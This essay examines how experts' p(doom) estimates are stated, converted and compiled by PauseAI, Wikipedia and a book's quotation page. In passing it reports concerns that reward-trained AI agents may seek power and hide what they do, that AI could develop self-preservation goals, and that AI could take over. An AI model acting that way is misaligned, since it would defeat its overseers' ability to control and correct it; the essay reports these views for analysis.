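Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He thought the industry, OpenAI included, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. If pressed for a number, he would put the "all-things-considered" risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three years.

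Christiano argues that AI may soon be able to do all the work of AI research, perhaps within several months but perhaps not for several years. Each improvement would then make the automated researchers better and more numerous, and six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the previous decade. Companies also train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which in his view could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He thinks recent incidents show that this danger is more than theoretical.

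The two percentages imply that he expects the risk to grow. If there is a 96 percent chance of getting through the first year and an 85 percent chance of getting through all three, the risk in each of the later years is about 5.9 percent:

0.96 × 0.941 × 0.941 = 0.85

In 2023 Christiano used "all-things-considered" to mean that his estimates allowed for efforts to prevent the danger. In 2026 he may have meant that, or that he had taken other people's views into account, or both.

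A careless update to a ranking would replace Christiano's 50 percent with 15 and make him look far more optimistic. The closest comparable figure in the 2023 post is his 22 percent for takeover, which had no deadline. If his total were still 22 percent, about two thirds of that risk would fall before September 2029. But the total has probably risen too, since he wrote that he "now" believed the near-term risk to be meaningful. Some readers on LessWrong thought he had softened his language because he was becoming a director, while another found the statement stark by his standards.

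Journalists mostly quoted Christiano's words, not his percentages. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quoted "Most people could die" but omitted his preceding condition, that people build superintelligence without more robust alignment and lose control of it. Axios included the condition in its round-up.

### Bengio's arithmetic

Bengio told Australia's ABC in July 2023 that he "got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic." The ABC reported that his inputs included a 50 percent chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade and a chance of more than 50 percent that AI or people would turn the technology against humanity at scale.

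If the chance of an attack assumes that human-level AI exists, the two inputs multiply to more than 25 percent:

0.5 × more than 0.5 = more than 0.25

Something else must have brought the answer down to 20. It was almost certainly the chance of surviving an attack. Bengio told the ABC that people had a good chance of holding off such attacks, but not 100 percent, "maybe 50 per cent". With all three parts, the sum works if he put the chance of an attack at 80 percent:

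0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20

An attack probability just above 50 percent would give about 12.5 percent, and a certain attack would give 25 percent. His 20 percent falls between the two, so it is consistent with what he said, though he probably didn't work it out this exactly.

The August 2025 and March 2026 versions of Wikipedia list Bengio's estimate as 50 percent, with a note quoting the probabilities he gave for human-level AI and for an attack. Someone had apparently mistaken an input to his estimate for the estimate itself. By late 2026, the entry was back to 20 percent and the note quoted his actual answer. The note still omits the chance of holding off an attack, so readers who multiply the numbers in it will get more than 25 percent and may think Bengio miscalculated.

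Bengio and Christiano were closer in 2023 than 20 and 50 percent suggest. Bengio's figure includes an even chance that human-level AI doesn't arrive within the decade, while Christiano's ten years start only when powerful AI exists. Assuming that human-level AI does arrive in time, Bengio's 20 percent becomes 40:

0.20 ÷ 0.5 = 0.40

That is twice Christiano's probability that most humans die and not far below his 46 percent for a ruined future. The comparison is rough because Bengio didn't define "catastrophic" and human-level AI may come before AI that makes labour obsolete.

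Each man's method may also have affected his estimate. Bengio multiplied the probabilities of steps that all have to happen, so each further step rated "maybe 50 percent" halves the result. Christiano added the probabilities of separate ways things could go wrong, so each new one raises the total. A person who is unsure about everything could get a low number by Bengio's method and a high one by Christiano's. Because both men stated the parts of their estimates, readers can at least check for this.

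### Whether Bengio still says 20 percent

Later in July 2023, Bengio (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee in written testimony that he and other leading scientists believed human-level AI could arrive within two decades, and possibly within a few years. His 20 percent estimate seems to count only AI that arrives in the first decade. If he had put the chance of human-level AI within two decades at 80 percent, the same method would have produced 32 percent.

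Bengio has continued to warn about extinction. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit with $30 million in funding, to build AI systems that are safe by design because they do not act as agents. That October he told The Wall Street Journal that machines far more intelligent than people could develop "preservation goals" of their own and threaten humanity's existence within a decade. This statement gives an outcome and a period but no probability. Fortune later republished the interview, and The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* reported that he had "renewed" his warning, though it gave the original date.

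It is unclear whether Bengio would still say 20 percent. The late-2026 Wikipedia table and Yudkowsky and Soares's page both rely on the 2023 interview, which suggests that he has not given a well-known newer figure. If he now put the chance of human-level AI within ten years at 90 percent instead of 50, for example, and kept his other estimates the same, his total would rise to 36 percent. But those other estimates may have changed too. He has little need of a new number, since he told the ABC in 2023 that even a 0.1 percent chance of doom would worry him enough to spend the rest of his life trying to prevent it.

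## Yann LeCun, Sam Altman and others: numbers made from words

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and was chief AI scientist at Meta until late 2025, has little patience with talk of extinction. Wikipedia's table lists his p(doom) as below 0.01 percent, with the note "Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". Bengio chose his own number, but a compiler apparently derived LeCun's from that comparison.

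### From an asteroid to 0.01 percent

| Page | Date | What it has for LeCun |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI, early draft | after November 2023 | "less likely than an asteroid" |
| TechRadar | 7 April 2024 | "<0.01%, or less likely than an asteroid wiping us out" |
| Wikipedia | copies from June 2025 onwards | <0.01%, with TechRadar's phrase in a note |
| Pause IA, in French | undated | less likely than "la chute d'un astéroïde" (the fall of an asteroid) |

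Wikipedia's editors took the figure from the TechRadar article they cite. The date in the row is the article's date, not the date LeCun spoke. The note puts TechRadar's paraphrase in quotation marks, so a reader would naturally take it for LeCun's own words.

TechRadar gave no source for the figure, but probably got it from PauseAI. It defines p(doom) as the chance that AI takes over or destroys us, for example by creating a biological weapon or starting a nuclear war. PauseAI gives the same examples in the same order, with a cyberattack added. Both pages describe LeCun as one of three godfathers of AI who works at Meta, and TechRadar ends by referring readers to a list of other people's estimates. But TechRadar gives Hinton's estimate as 10 percent within 20 years, while PauseAI's draft had 30 years, so the writer either misread the list or also used another source.

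PauseAI's draft probably predates TechRadar's article. It describes Emmett Shear as a former chief executive of OpenAI, a job he held for a few days in November 2023, so it can't be older than that. It has no row for Roman Yampolskiy, who tops the later versions and whose estimate of 99.999999 percent was in the news by the time of TechRadar's article. PauseAI would probably have included him if it had written the draft after that. PauseAI also most likely converted the words into numbers, since a list ranked by percentage needs a number for everyone.

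It is unclear where or when LeCun made the comparison. He mentioned an asteroid while arguing with Yudkowsky on Twitter in April 2023, but he was accusing Yudkowsky of "scaremongering about an asteroid", not giving odds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz posted the argument on LessWrong as *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*. One reader asked whether LeCun was on record as putting the risk even below 0.1 percent. Others cited his statements, including that the idea of AI wanting to take over was "preposterous", but nobody gave a number. The percentage therefore probably dates from the following twelve months.

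So Wikipedia certainly used TechRadar, TechRadar probably used PauseAI, and the link from PauseAI back to LeCun is unproven.

The wording also changed as the comparison was repeated. "Less likely than an asteroid" doesn't specify what the asteroid does. In TechRadar's version it wipes us out, while in Pause IA's *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques* it only falls, and small asteroids fall to Earth all the time.

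If LeCun did mean an asteroid that kills everybody, the risk is far smaller than 0.01 percent per century. An asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs arrives roughly once in 100 million years, so the chance of one in any given century is about one in a million, or 0.0001 percent. That is a hundred times lower than the limit in Wikipedia's table. The chance reaches 0.01 percent only over 10,000 years. "Below 0.01 percent" is still true of a risk that small, but whoever chose the number probably just wanted a small, round one.

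### What LeCun thinks will prevent it

LeCun's reasons explain his view better than the percentage does. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he called the idea of a grave threat "preposterously ridiculous" at a press event in Paris in June 2023. He said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years. But he said they would run in a data centre with an off switch, and "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't ..." He compared worrying about AI now to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one.

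His confidence therefore depends heavily on what people do, which the figure "<0.01%" doesn't show. One of Mowshowitz's readers distinguished the claim that there is no threat from the claim that people will see the threat and stop. LeCun seems to hold the second. Whether he is right depends on how much warning people get, and on whether a company such as Meta would abandon a product it couldn't make safe. Somebody who agreed with him about the technology but doubted the companies could arrive at a far higher number.

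LeCun used a different comparison in September 2026, when he was running his own company, AMI Labs. He said any guess was a wild one, but that p(doom) was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" (Axios). This implies a much looser upper limit than his asteroid comparison. If somebody puts the chance of a nuclear holocaust this century at 5 percent, "a lot less" could mean half a percent, which is fifty times the limit in Wikipedia's table. It could also mean one in a million. LeCun may have become slightly more worried, or he may just have picked a familiar catastrophe. It's impossible to tell which from the remark, because nobody knows how likely he thinks nuclear war is.

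Longterm Wiki, edited in 2026, gives Yann LeCun a lower p(doom) than PauseAI or Wikipedia does. Its page *Yann LeCun* lists the figure as "~0%" and the confidence as "high", citing a 2024 TechCrunch interview. It is unclear whether the confidence is LeCun's or the editors'. The evidence is that he called the danger "complete B.S.", which PC Gamer's *Will AI grow so powerful it can threaten us?* gives as his answer to the question in the headline. The page's data file also has a summary, in a field labelled "llmSummary" and so presumably written by a large language model, which mentions "his ~0% AI extinction risk estimate" (Longterm Wiki). The summary therefore presents a number inferred from a dismissive remark as LeCun's own estimate.

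"About zero" is a fair reading of "complete B.S.", and LeCun might well accept it. He might also accept "below 0.01 percent". Readers can tell which side he is on from either number. But a reader who compared the two pages could think he had given two different estimates, although he may never have given any.

### Above zero

Wikipedia's table lists Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, at ">0%". The note quotes an interview from 1 October 2025, in which he called the probability "big enough to take seriously". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has the same figure. His note, "Worth researching really carefully", comes from a February 2024 episode of the podcast Hard Fork. Lina Khan had said "maybe like 15%" on the same podcast three months earlier.

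">0%" is the safest translation of what the two men said, but it loses nearly everything they meant. It also fits Yudkowsky and, as far as anybody can tell, LeCun. "Big enough to take seriously" at least rules out risks that people ignore every day, but it still covers a wide range, since Bengio would take 0.1 percent seriously and Altman could have had 20 percent in mind.

Hassabis's phrase isn't really about probability, because whether a danger is worth researching also depends on how bad it would be and how much the research could help. A one in 10,000 chance of losing eight billion lives is an expected loss of 800,000 lives, which would justify plenty of careful research. Hassabis could share LeCun's supposed figure and still have given the same answer.

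Altman had been clearer about the outcome than about the odds. Taylor reported that in early 2023 he called the bad case "lights-out for all of us". That remark and his later phrase don't establish that he sees a serious chance of everybody dying, because they are more than two years apart and he may have been thinking of something milder in 2025.

In the May 2026 copy of its ranking, PauseAI avoided the problem by leaving both men out, presumably because ">0%" can't be ranked. The list therefore omits the heads of two of the most important AI companies but includes Khan, because she agreed to pick a number.

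Grady Booch, an American software engineer, gave a comparison that does have a numerical value. He put his p(doom) at the probability of all the oxygen in his room moving spontaneously to one corner and suffocating him. A small room holds about 10²⁶ oxygen molecules. If the corner is an eighth of the room, and each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere, the probability that they are all in the corner at a given moment is

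(1/8)^(10²⁶) ≈ 10^(−9 × 10²⁵)

Written out as a decimal, this probability has about 90 million billion billion zeros before the first nonzero digit. Nobody can be that sure of anything, so Booch was obviously joking, but Wikipedia's "c. 0%" conveys what he meant. TechRadar evidently didn't know about Booch's comparison, published four months earlier, when it said of LeCun that "no one else is even close to being so optimistic".

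A zero can also reflect a different definition of doom. In June 2025 Wikipedia listed Richard Sutton, another Turing Award winner, at 0 percent. By August a copy of the table on the Sizzltek wiki had a note that Sutton does not consider human extinction necessarily bad. A person with that opinion could expect AI to replace humanity and still put the probability of "doom" at zero. Sutton's zero may therefore not have been a forecast about survival, unlike LeCun's near-zero, which is a forecast that people will survive. Wikipedia's editors had removed Sutton's row by late 2026.

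### Two ranges of 10 to 90 percent

Wikipedia lists both Holden Karnofsky and Jan Leike at 10 to 90 percent. Neither of them reached those limits by working out an estimate, and the limits mean something different for each.

In August 2022, Karnofsky, a former head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote about how to align very powerful AI if somebody developed it very soon. He used a method he calls nearcasting, which he described on his blog, Cold Takes, as talking about the "easiest-to-visualize, closest-to-today situation" instead of a distant future, and then asking how the picture might change if things went differently. He wrote in the 2022 post that even this easier question was hard, and that he had little sympathy for anybody "highly confident that AI takeover would or would not happen", by which he meant anybody who put the odds under 10 percent or over 90.

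That is a judgement about other people's confidence. Karnofsky presumably had a figure of his own somewhere between the limits, but it could have been 15 or 80. He was also writing about an AI takeover in one imagined near future, so his overall probability could lie outside the band altogether. If he had thought takeover 30 percent likely in that scenario but only 2 percent likely in every other, and had given the scenario one chance in five, his total would have been 7.6 percent:

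0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2% = 7.6%

Wikipedia's note quotes the whole passage, which shows what Karnofsky meant, but someone who reads only the row would think he had considered the question and formed almost no opinion.

Leike's range came from Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in 2023, when Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team. Wiblin asked what probability he would give to "a very bad outcome from AI", and whether it had gone up or down over the past year. Leike didn't think the question was very useful. He said his answer would depend more on his mood than on the world, and an accurate figure would have to cover an enormous number of scenarios. He thought people, even individual researchers, could still do a lot to change the outcome, so he preferred to ask how to improve it.

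Wiblin then said he hadn't spent long on the question, but guessed that his own p(doom) was between 10 and 90 percent. He said the exact number within that range would hardly affect what he did from day to day. "Yeah. That's probably the range I would give too," Leike said, and went back to explaining why he was optimistic.

The range came from Wiblin, who has no row in the table. Leike let it pass because such a wide guess was hard to disagree with. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* handles this fairly well by printing Wiblin's sentences in brackets above Leike's reply, so readers can see who supplied the numbers, but it leaves out Leike's complaint about the question.

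It is tempting to take the middle of such a range. PauseAI ranks Leike between Emad Mostaque, who gave 50 percent, and Paul Christiano, whose place there matches his higher figure. That suggests it counts "10 to 90" as about 50. But Leike told Wiblin that his team's approach to alignment was "pretty likely going to work, actually". Suppose he gave it three chances in four, and assumed that failure would always end very badly. He also worried about misuse, and about an economy that serves companies while people fall by the wayside, so add a 10 percent chance of a very bad outcome even if alignment works. The total is

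1 − 0.75 × 0.9 = 32.5%

This figure is only an illustration. It falls well within the range but is far from the 50% that Leike's place in PauseAI's order suggests.

Wikipedia lists Shane Legg, a cofounder of Google DeepMind, at about 5 to 50 percent, and he did choose both numbers himself. In the 2011 interview behind that entry, he was asked about human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. He replied, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. A range is a reasonable way to record this, but it leaves out the main part of his answer, which was that he didn't know.

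### Yudkowsky's five nines

In METR's June 2024 recording, Eliezer Yudkowsky's fellow pessimist Hinton put Yudkowsky's probability of AI catastrophe at 99.999 percent. The correction on the website for Yudkowsky's book calls that figure "an insane degree of confidence".

Wikipedia lists Yudkowsky at more than 95 percent. That is a very different belief from 99.999 percent, though the two figures would nearly overlap on a chart. Humanity has a one in 20 chance of surviving at 95 percent and a one in 100,000 chance at 99.999 percent, which is 5,000 times smaller. To justify the higher figure, a forecaster would have to make 100,000 similar predictions and get about one wrong.

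Hinton may have been exaggerating for effect, or he may have had Yampolskiy in mind, whose estimate had been in the news that spring. Reports of Yampolskiy's figure also vary. Axios gave it as 99.99 percent in September 2026, which implies a chance of survival 10,000 times as high as TechRadar's 99.999999 percent does. People mostly seem to take a figure with this many nines to mean "practically certain" and write down as many nines as they remember.

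Wikipedia's row for Yudkowsky doesn't use the number Hinton mistakenly gave for him, but it easily could have. Hinton, a Nobel laureate, gave the number on camera in a video that the table already cites for his own estimate, so an editor would have had a better source than TechRadar.

### Whether sceptics need a number

Compilers have a good reason to include people who won't give a percentage, because those who answer with a number are mostly people who already take the question seriously. *P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is an example. The user bardoonii collected estimates from podcasts about AI safety, and wrote of LeCun only that he "thinks the whole framing is wrong". After readers voted the post down, somebody suggested that the range in the title left out a lot of people. In reply, bardoonii agreed that the selection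 was biased, since sceptics rarely appear on those podcasts and, when they do, push back on the premise "rather than giving a number".

Counting people who reject the question as zero can lower an average considerably. If four of ten researchers answer 10, 20, 40 and 90 percent and the other six reject the question, the average of the four answers is 40 percent. Entering the other six as zero lowers it to 16 percent. The first average leaves out most of the group, and the second includes six answers that nobody gave. Some of the six may think the risk is negligible, while others, like Leike before Wiblin helped him answer, may think a number would be meaningless.

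The lists should include sceptics, but their rows don't need percentages. "No figure given; 'a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust', September 2026" would be more informative about LeCun's view than "<0.01%", and it would quote his own words. Readers couldn't sort such entries by probability, though. Wikipedia compromises by putting a number in the row and the words in a note, which works for careful readers but fails when somebody copies the row without the note.

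Vague words can hide disagreement about risk. In April 2023, LeCun told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on Facebook that neither Bengio nor Hinton believed AI would kill us all "with any significant probability" (a reader copied the exchange into the comments on *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*). Aaronson pointed out that Bengio had signed a letter calling for a pause, and that Hinton had called the end of humanity "not inconceivable". LeCun insisted that Bengio was worried about political and economic disruption, and doubted that he feared a sudden loss of control. With words like "significant", LeCun could believe that he, Bengio and Hinton more or less agreed. In July, Bengio put the probability at 20 percent. That number clarified his view because he had chosen it himself, and the simplest way to improve LeCun's row would be to ask LeCun for his own number.

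## Campaign lists: PauseAI's ranking and the quotation page for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* ranks estimates by percentage. At the top, PauseAI warns that people define doom differently and that many estimates have no time horizon, "which makes comparing a bit difficult". LeCun's percentage probably originated on this list.

The 31 rows in the May 2026 copy cover 22 people, four groups of survey respondents and, for comparison, five familiar dangers. Each row has a name and a percentage that links to its source. Most also have a job description, and some have a short note. Below the ranking, PauseAI asks visitors to join.

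The links are useful because readers who doubt a figure can look for the original statement. But the ranking has no date column, and it gives years only for two surveys. A note says that Hinton "recently" put good outcomes at "kinda 50-50", but the same note appears in a copy from November 2024, so his remark is at least eighteen months old. The ranking also still says that LeCun "works at Meta", although he left months ago.

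In an index of its website, PauseAI describes the list as showing how likely various researchers think it is that AI will cause human extinction. The list itself defines doom more broadly, to include the collapse of society after a cyberattack. It also gives estimates from people who are not researchers, such as Lina Khan and Elon Musk.

### Russian roulette and BASE jumping

The five comparison rows are ten pulls of the trigger in Russian roulette, a gunshot wound to the chest, a single pull of the trigger, a year of weekly BASE jumping (parachuting from cliffs and buildings) and the yearly risk of a shark attack. They make the percentages easier to picture. A 20 percent risk, for example, is slightly higher than the risk from a single pull of the trigger in Russian roulette.

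The roulette figures come from arithmetic. MathWorld's *Russian Roulette* puts the chance of death at one in six for a six-chamber revolver with one cartridge. (The real chance is slightly lower, because the weight of the cartridge tends to bring it to rest near the bottom, away from the firing pin.) If the player spins the chambers before each of ten pulls, the chance of dying is

1 − (5/6)¹⁰ = 83.8%

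This fits the row's place between Yudkowsky, at more than 95 percent, and Dan Hendrycks, at more than 80. The other three comparisons are presumably based on records of what happened to people. All five differ from a p(doom), which is a belief about something that has never happened.

They also have a stated exposure: one wound, one or ten pulls, or one year. Most of the beliefs have none, which can change the comparison. PauseAI's ranking places a 20 percent chance of doom far above BASE jumping, whether the 20 percent covers ten years or a century. If one BASE jump in 2,300 is fatal, somebody who jumps every week for a year has about a 2.2 percent chance of dying. Assuming constant risk, a 20 percent chance of doom within ten years is also about 2.2 percent a year, but over a century it is only 0.22 percent a year, a tenth of the jumper's risk.

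Globaia's chart *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* compares AI with other dangers by converting risks to yearly rates. It leaves one survey's 10 percent unconverted because the researchers who answered were given no date. The same rule would keep most of the estimates in PauseAI's ranking, which also lack dates, off the yearly scale.

In another respect, the comparison rows make doom look milder than it would be, because a gunshot kills one person, while human extinction would kill about eight billion and prevent any later generations.

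### How the ranking changed

PauseAI's web host has kept numbered drafts of the site, which show how the list developed. The drafts' exact dates are uncertain, and some may never have been public.

| Copy | Rows | First row | Note on Hinton's figure | Note on Vitalik Buterin's figure | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI, draft 79 | 19 | LeCun | extinction in the next 30 years "if unregulated" | "Specifically means AI takeover" | an app for estimating your own |
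| PauseAI, draft 150 | 22 | LeCun | "wipe out humanity in the next 20 years" | none | the same app |
| PauseAI, draft 180, online by November 2024 | 23 | LeCun | "Kinda 50-50" on good outcomes, earlier 10% | none | a call to join |
| PauseAI, May 2026 | 31 | Roman Yampolskiy | the same | none | a call to join |

Successive revisions of Hinton's note removed first the condition about regulation and then the time horizon. TechRadar probably took its 20-year horizon for Hinton from the middle version, so its writer may not have misread anything.

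Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, stayed between LeCun and Hinton on the list when his note disappeared. The note was still in PauseAI's draft 109, which added the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, and it is unclear why it later disappeared. Without it, readers will apply the definition at the top of the page and assume that Buterin's figure also covers engineered pandemics and nuclear war. If he thought those dangers were likely too, his figure under that definition would have been higher.

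PauseAI updated some job descriptions. It listed Kokotajlo as an "OpenAI researcher" in draft 150 and as a former one in draft 158, which was online by October 2024. Every version listed Khan as head of the FTC.

The change of order made the most difference to casual visitors, because the two versions would have given anyone who saw only the top of the page opposite impressions of what experts believe. In November 2024 the first five rows were LeCun, a group of expert forecasters, Buterin, machine learning researchers and Khan, all at 15 percent or lower. In the May 2026 copy the first five people were Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky, Hendrycks, Kokotajlo and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who all think doom more likely than not.

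Rankings usually list the highest first, so this may not have been meant to mislead. PauseAI also added three people between those two copies. LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman and statistician Nate Silver are in the lower half, and Stability AI founder Emad Mostaque was listed at 50 percent.

### Averages among the names

PauseAI ranks survey averages alongside individuals' estimates. For machine learning researchers it uses the mean, which a few very high answers can raise sharply, and gives the median (the middle answer) only in a note. If nine researchers answer 5 percent and one answers 95 percent, the mean is 14 percent and the median is 5 percent. The survey medians in PauseAI's note are 5 to 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded, so ranking by the median would have moved the row down.

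Nineteen of the 22 named people rank above even the mean for machine learning researchers, and half rank above the row for a gunshot wound to the chest. The people on the list are therefore much more worried than the field as a whole, probably because sceptics seldom give a number.

A campaigner could fairly reply that machine learning researchers would like to think the technology they build is safe. That objection doesn't apply to the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction and no obvious stake in AI. They rank below everyone except LeCun, though skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to forecasting human extinction.

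The note beside the superforecasters' entry contains the list's best evidence that estimates depend on how the outcome is defined. In the same study, experts on the subject put the existential risk from AI at 3 percent and the risk of an AI catastrophe at 12 percent. A fourfold difference between two people in the ranking could therefore arise simply because they had different outcomes in mind.

PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, is listed with a p(doom) of 40 percent. According to the note in his row, the remaining 60 percent "consists largely of 'we can pause'", so he expects much of humanity's chance of survival to come from the policy he campaigns for. If, for example, 50 of those 60 points depended on a pause, his p(doom) without one would be 90 percent.

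### Yampolskiy's eight nines

Roman Yampolskiy, who directs a cybersecurity laboratory at the University of Louisville, had no row in the earliest drafts of PauseAI's list. On 12 March 2024 he posted "I am at 99.999999%" on X, with a link to the list. By draft 150, PauseAI had added him at the pessimistic end. In April, TechRadar, which probably drew on the list, put his number under its headline.

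Yampolskiy gave the figure in response to the list, and it was then added as a row. The list probably helped spread the figure through the press, though it wasn't necessarily every reporter's source. Windows Central's *AI safety researcher warns there's a 99.999999% probability AI will end humanity* links the figure to remarks Yampolskiy made to Business Insider, so he may have repeated it to a journalist.

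A ranking may also influence the numbers people choose. Someone who is more pessimistic than a person already listed above 95 percent has to give a figure even closer to 100 percent. Yampolskiy may have meant mainly that he was more certain than everyone else.

Taken literally, Yampolskiy's figure gives humanity one chance in 100 million, a thousandth of the chance implied by the 99.999% that Hinton wrongly attributed to Yudkowsky. But Yampolskiy's reasons make the number seem less strange. In an interview with Lex Fridman, described in Windows Central's *Will AI end humanity?*, he said that safety would require a perpetual safety machine, because AI keeps improving after it passes any particular set of checks. He also pointed out that people had made every large language model do something its developers didn't intend.

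If people must stay safe for ever, a small risk that never falls will eventually add up to near certainty. At a constant 1 percent a year, the chance of disaster reaches 99.9 percent after about 690 years and 99.999999 percent after about 1,830. To get there within a century, humanity would have to play Russian roulette once a year:

1 − (5/6)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.999999%

PauseAI's ranking has no time horizon, so the figure could reflect either terror about the coming decades or a much calmer belief that nobody can control something dangerous indefinitely.

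The argument also depends on the yearly risk not shrinking over time. If it started at 1 percent and halved every ten years as people learned to make AI safer, the total risk over all time would be only about 18 percent. Yampolskiy would presumably answer that more capable AI makes the problem harder, so the risk won't fall. That position is reasonable, but it would be remarkable to put the chance that it's wrong at only one in 100 million.

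Windows Central has printed more than one version of his number. Its article about the Fridman interview gives 99.9 percent, but in 2025 its *ChatGPT downplays AI's threat to humanity* returned to 99.999999 percent.

### From a web page to a picture

Windows Central illustrated the 99.9 percent article with an image captioned "List of P(doom) values from r/ChatGPT", a discussion group on Reddit. The first four words of the caption match the title of PauseAI's page except for a capital letter, so the image was most likely a screenshot of that page. The article doesn't mention PauseAI.

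A screenshot of the ranking keeps the names and numbers but loses the links to their sources. If it is cropped to the ranking alone, it also loses the warning about definitions. Screenshots don't update when PauseAI corrects its page, so someone who found one in 2026 would still see the old figures, with no sign that the page had changed.

The article also calls p(doom) "an equation used to determine the probability" that AI ends humanity. Windows Central's earlier story called it a theorem. A reader who believed this would think that Yampolskiy and Kokotajlo had calculated their answers with a common formula and that the ranking listed the results.

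PauseAI's French counterpart, Pause IA, translated the list, including its notes and its instruction to click for the source. The translation is more helpful than the original in places; for example, it explains what the FTC does and what several abbreviations stand for. But its title attributes the estimates to scientists ("des scientifiques"), although the list includes Khan, Musk and the blogger Scott Alexander.

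Two errors in the French translation change the meaning. PauseAI warns that many people don't give a time horizon, but in the French version opinions differ about when a catastrophe would probably happen, which implies that everyone has given a date. The translation also treats Meindertsma's remaining 60 percent as a share of people, "les 60 % restants considèrent" that a pause is possible, so his own uncertainty reads like a poll in which a majority favours PauseAI's main demand. This was surely an accident, but a sceptic might think it was deliberate.

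### Quotations from people who signed one statement

*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, the page for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes eleven people without ranking them. Each quotation has a year, and several include the interviewer's question. Unlike PauseAI's list, the page can include people who give a reason but no percentage. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, and Stuart Russell are both quoted without a percentage. Sutskever says that current training methods rely on people supervising AI, which they won't be able to do reliably once AI is much smarter than they are.

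The questions show differences between estimates that a table would hide. An interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, for the probability of "Victoria Krakovna dying from AI before 2100". She said "like 20 percent or something", off the top of her head. Bengio's 20 percent, on the same page, is for things turning out "catastrophic". A ranking would put the two level, but Krakovna could die in an AI-assisted attack that most people survived, so her answer doesn't give her probability of extinction.

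PauseAI lists Mostaque only by name, company and percentage. On the book's page, he says that his 50 percent is for "an undefined time period", and describes AI systems that run critical infrastructure and wipe everyone out. He calls this a coin toss, "especially given the approach we are taking right now", which suggests he thinks a different approach would improve the odds.

The quotation page for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" shortens some quotations, including Hinton's, but the larger problem is its selection of people. All eleven people quoted signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction. The page mentions LeCun only as having shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. The lowest percentage anyone gives is 5 percent, the bottom of Shane Legg's range. PauseAI's list at least shows that some people think the danger is negligible.

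Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers about the selection, but only after the last quotation. They open with a broader sample, a 2022 survey of 738 people from two academic AI conferences, in which 48 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Slightly more than half therefore saw less than a 10 percent chance, and none of the quotations represents their view.

A long footnote on the page also criticises the practice it documents. Yudkowsky and Soares compare p(doom) figures to baseball cards and object to people "ghoulishly trading" them at parties as if they belonged to a science fiction story. They don't think the numbers are necessarily close to reality, but they want readers to take them as a sign that experts throughout the field are reporting "a genuine emergency".

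This position is consistent, since a witness can misjudge the distance to a fire and still be right that there is one. But the argument works only if the witnesses would have reported no fire when there was none, and a page of people who all signed the same warning isn't evidence of that. The survey is better evidence because its respondents didn't have to be alarmed to take part.

### Whether a low figure is enough

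Both campaigns argue that the case for stopping doesn't depend on the high numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares would act at 5 percent, and PauseAI expects visitors to agree with it "however high" their own p(doom) is. PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* cites an average of 14 percent and makes the familiar comparison with boarding a plane. That average assumes somebody builds superintelligence, but the researchers' row in the ranking omits this condition.

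If the argument is right, the order of the ranking hardly matters, because people who put the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent and at 90 percent should both want a pause. Disputes over Christiano's place or Musk's upper limit then make no difference to what anyone should do. Only LeCun and the superforecasters rank below a year of BASE jumping, a risk few parents would accept for their children. Most of the list's faults therefore don't weaken the argument, as long as the low figures aren't far too high.

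The argument for a pause also assumes that pausing would reduce the risk by enough to outweigh the harm it causes. At a 5 percent risk of extinction, the expected loss among eight billion people is 400 million lives. A ten-year pause that lowered the risk to 4 percent would save 80 million lives on average. But if it also delayed medical advances that would have saved 10 million people a year, 100 million people would die because of the delay, more than the pause saved. If the pause lowered the risk to 2 percent instead, it would save 240 million lives on average, far more than the delay would lose. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for a pause in both examples.

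The decisive number is how much a pause would change the risk. Meindertsma's note gives a rough idea of his estimate. Yudkowsky and Soares would like people to state the risk both with and without a pause, but none of the quotations on their page gives both.

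## The Wikipedia table of named estimates

Wikipedia's table of p(doom) values lists people alphabetically rather than by their estimates, starting with a software engineer who goes by the name 15. On 5 December 2026, the table had 39 rows.

A full row has a name, a photograph, a percentage, a date, a description of the person and a reference. The descriptions, under the heading "Notes", list jobs and prizes, such as "CEO of Anthropic", while any details about the estimate itself are in a footnote at the bottom of the page. The table has no column for the outcome being estimated, the period it covers or any conditions on it.

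### Counting the rows

| What the row or its footnote states | Rows | Which rows count |
|---|---|---|
| No date | 9 | those with an empty date cell |
| Event definition | 5 | 15, Aaronson, Christiano, Hubinger, Karnofsky |
| Time horizon | 4 | 15, Christiano, Hubinger, Yampolskiy |
| Condition | 3 | Christiano, Irving, Karnofsky |
| At least one of the last three | 7 | all the people named above |
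| All three | 1 | Christiano |

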